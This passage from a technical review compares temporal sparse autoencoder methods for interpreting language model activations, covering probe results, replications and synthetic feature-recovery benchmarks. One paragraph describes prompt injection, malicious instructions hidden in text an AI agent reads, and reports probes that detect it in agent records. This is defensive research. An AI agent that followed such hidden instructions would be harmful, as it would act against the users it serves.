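*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives the weights of the two reconstruction errors as 0.2 for the high-level features and 0.8 for all features. For the contrastive term, take a batch of N pairs of neighbouring tokens, and let uᵢ and uᵢ′ be the high-level codes of the two tokens in pair i. The term is

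−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, uᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(uᵢ, uⱼ′)) ],

plus a second copy with the roles of the two tokens swapped. Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for codes that point the same way and 0 for codes with no active features in common. If the high-level features were constant, every similarity would be 1, and with N = 1,000 each copy would equal log 1,000, or 6.91. The best possible value is 5.91, when neighbours match perfectly and other pairs share nothing. So a code that never changes gains nothing, which removes the trivial way of being stable.

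Unlike SlowVAE's prior, which allows rare jumps, the contrastive term in a T-SAE only rewards stability. When a text moves from biology to law, the two tokens on either side of the change still count as a matching pair, and training pushes their codes together. Cosine similarity also stays the same if we rotate all the high-level codes. The term can therefore influence which information ends up in the high-level group, but only the sparsity of the codes can determine how that information divides into individual features.

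Bhalla and colleagues cite the work on sparse transitions as a precedent, but they give no theorem that their method recovers the true features. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) states such theorems for a different temporal method, assuming that each concept directly influences only a few others. The smoothness assumption is also open to doubt. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) objects that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs often activate at scattered positions rather than on runs of adjacent tokens.

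### Tests of meaning, context and grammar

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs with 16,000 features on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model from 2024. Both models are far smaller than current ones. The researchers compared T-SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs. Like T-SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs are trained so that a smaller group of features can reconstruct the activation by itself. They had the same 20/80 split, so they are a good control for the contrastive term.

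The T-SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the others. It explained 94% of the variance on Pythia and 75% on Gemma, one percentage point less than the best alternative on each.

The main test used readouts, which language model researchers call *probes*. The probes tested for meaning using the subject of an exam question, for context using the identity of the question, and for syntax using each token's part of speech. T-SAEs did clearly better than both kinds of SAE on meaning and context, with little or no loss on syntax. The table shows, in percentage points, how changes to the method affected probes that used only five features on Pythia.

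| Change to the T-SAE | Meaning | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise squared change instead of using the contrastive term | −7 | −10 | +1 |
| Match each token with a random earlier one | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| Make 50% of the features high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| Make 10% of the features high-level | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The first row is evidence that the comparison with other texts matters, because a plain penalty on change did worse. The next two rows look more like a trade-off, because context improves but syntax gets worse.

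The separation between the two groups is also incomplete. Meaning and context were concentrated in the high-level features, as intended, but syntax was spread equally over both groups. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the first reconstruction term, which makes the high-level features reconstruct the whole activation, including syntactic information.

A later replication had mixed results. Bhalla and colleagues measured each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. On Pythia, the average was 0.09 for high-level features and 0.17 for low-level ones. When Luo and colleagues retrained the method on a version of Pythia-160M, the order reversed, with 0.18 for high-level features and 0.11 for low-level ones. On Gemma, they reproduced the original figures of 0.10 and 0.15. Reserving a group of features for stable information evidently doesn't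 guarantee that they will be more stable than the others.

### A shortcut in safety data

Bhalla and colleagues also applied a T-SAE to a dataset that Anthropic released for training models to be helpful and harmless. Each example has two responses to the same request, one that a human rater chose and one the rater rejected. For the first 1,000 examples, they computed which features were more active in the rejected responses.

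Some of the results were related to harm, as one would hope, including "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others, such as "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language", had no obvious connection with it. These led to the finding that rejected responses averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8, because raters often preferred a short, irrelevant answer to a long, harmful one. A model trained on these ratings could learn the shortcut of preferring short answers.

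This is a realistic use of feature analysis, since nobody had to name the shortcut in advance. But a person had to connect the odd features with length, and the list was noisy. The feature with the largest difference had the label "varied text concepts", and "phone numbers" was also among the top 15. The Matryoshka SAE did worse, with features such as "specific bicycle components". The study did not train a model without the shortcut.

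In a separate test, Bhalla and colleagues increased single features while Gemma was writing. Across 30 features, the T-SAE gave a better balance between expressing the feature and keeping the text coherent than the other SAEs. Strongly increasing a Matryoshka SAE's features often made the model repeat the same token.

### Splitting activations into predictable and new parts

Lubana and colleagues propose a different remedy, *Temporal Feature Analysis*. It writes each activation as a sum of two parts:

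x_t = D·p_t + D·n_t,

where D is a shared matrix of feature directions. The predictable code p_t is a weighted average of codes computed from earlier tokens, with weights from an attention layer. The method subtracts D·p_t from the activation and encodes the rest with an ordinary SAE, which gives the new code n_t. Only n_t has to be sparse. The prior still treats the new codes as independent over time, but the full activations can now be strongly related.

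On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into a slowly varying half and a quickly varying half, and measured how closely each code matched each half on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Code | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

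An average over the past necessarily varies slowly, so this table mostly confirms that the method does what its design requires. Tests with known structure are more informative. In 50 artificial stories with clear event boundaries, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar within an event than across events, while the similarity of ordinary SAE codes hardly differed. In another test, Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma a random walk through a network of nine words, which it could learn only from that text. They then replaced the predictable code of the last token with that of another word. For four of the nine words, the model's next prediction changed as the network implied, and no other code had this effect.

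The predictable part is useful as a whole, but it is not sparse. In Luo and colleagues' models, the combined code had about 2,700 active entries per token on Pythia and 3,700 on Gemma, compared with about 20 for an SAE. The attention layer also added about a billion parameters. Their version explained 62% of the variance on Gemma, less than the 73% explained by a BatchTopK SAE. They used half as many training tokens as Lubana and colleagues, which may account for some of the disagreement.

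### A timescale for each feature

T-SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis both decide in advance where slow information should go. The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues instead learns how long each feature should last. An ordinary sparse encoder produces an activation aⱼ(t) for feature j at token t, and the feature keeps a running state

sⱼ(t) = λⱼ·sⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ)·aⱼ(t).

The decoder reconstructs the language model's activation from the states. Each feature has one additional parameter, λⱼ, which lies between 0 and 0.999 and is trained along with the other parameters. A large λⱼ lowers the training loss only if it improves reconstruction.

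Most features were fast. On Pythia-160M the median λⱼ was 0.125, so a feature with the median value keeps only an eighth of its state after one token. On Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, the median was 0.338. Fast features tended to respond to specific strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No.", and slow ones to topics such as cosmology.

To test whether slow features track the subject of a text, Luo and colleagues joined passages from exam questions on different subjects and trained probes to predict the current subject. The table shows AUROC on Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. It includes two controls that average the features of an already trained BatchTopK SAE over time. In the column for 1% of features, the entries marked "slowest" use the features with the largest λⱼ, and the others use randomly selected features.

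| Method | Variance explained | AUROC, 1% of features | AUROC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Averaged afterwards, λ = 0.9 for all | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Averaged afterwards, λⱼ learned | 0.73 | 0.56 (slowest) | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 (slowest) | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of features, about 164, contain nearly all the subject information that the probe can get from the full set. This required learning the features and timescales together. However, the best score with all features came from averaging an ordinary SAE's activations, which made reconstruction much worse. The subject of a passage is easy to recover from any long average, so the Persistent SAE's contribution is to concentrate that information in a few features without labels.

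Luo and colleagues also tried the method on *prompt injection*, in which a malicious instruction is hidden in text that an AI agent reads. They ran records of agents' work through Gemma and trained a probe at the end of the suspicious text to detect an injection. They used only failed attacks so that the probe could not rely on spotting a harmful action. Fast features and ordinary SAEs detected the injection best at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens, while slow features kept a clearer signal.

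Memory in the states can explain only part of this. The slowest of the paper's example features for Gemma has λⱼ = 0.918, so it retains 1.4% of its state after 50 tokens and almost nothing after 350. Unless the probe relied on much slower features, the same features must have become active again later in the text. Luo and colleagues also suggest that both memory and reactivation contribute.

### When nobody knows the true features

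Subjects and parts of speech are categories that people chose. A successful probe shows that the features contain information about these categories in an accessible form, but the language model's own information may be divided up differently. Probes therefore test whether the features agree with human labels, without testing whether the true features have been recovered.

Even poor features can do well on such tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. On probes that use few features, these SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. On a measure of how well a language model can explain the features, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90. One of these controls was not fully random, because it let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees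 from its starting point. Still, the small gaps make it risky to treat a few points on a probe as evidence of recovery.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs directly on synthetic activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, and counted a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features for every token, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three designs 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

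*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features that were correlated and arranged in hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" could be active only when "dog" was. No SAE design recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had the highest MCC, which the paper computed from the similarity of directions. Another design reconstructed better, partly by fitting the overlap between directions instead of learning the features.

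Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that SAEs generally fail to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents a training algorithm with a proof that it recovers features. The algorithm found nearly all of 4,096 synthetic features when only three were active at a time.

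The two synthetic benchmarks draw each activation independently, so their data has no temporal order. They show that good reconstruction is weak evidence of feature recovery, but they cannot show whether a temporal prior improves recovery. Testing that would require synthetic sequences in which known features persist and change at known rates, like the artificial image pairs used to test SlowVAE.

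### Do separate runs find the same features?

Researchers can measure agreement between runs without knowing the true features, but agreement does not prove that the runs recovered them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes the usual method, which pairs the feature directions of two SAEs and counts the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The runs shared just 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with the standard penalty did, although TopK had the best recovery in the synthetic tests. Smaller SAEs share more of their features across runs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in another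 run when the SAE had 512 features, and 54.5% did when it had 32,768.

Luo and colleagues compared Persistent SAEs trained from different initial values of λⱼ. The median timescale barely changed, from 0.134 to 0.142. This doesn't settle whether the runs learned the same features, because different sets of features can have the same mix of fast and slow ones.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the disagreement. The features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Many of the others lie in small groups of dimensions that appear in every run but are divided into features differently each time. This resembles the rotated position and size of the white square, which could be recovered as a pair but not as separate axes.

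Time could in principle help to fix those axes if the features in a group change at different moments. The contrastive term of a T-SAE cannot use these differences in timing, because rotations do not affect it. The running state of a Persistent SAE can distinguish features only if their timescales differ, and slow feature analysis has the same limit. A prior on sparse changes, like SlowVAE's, would not need different timescales.
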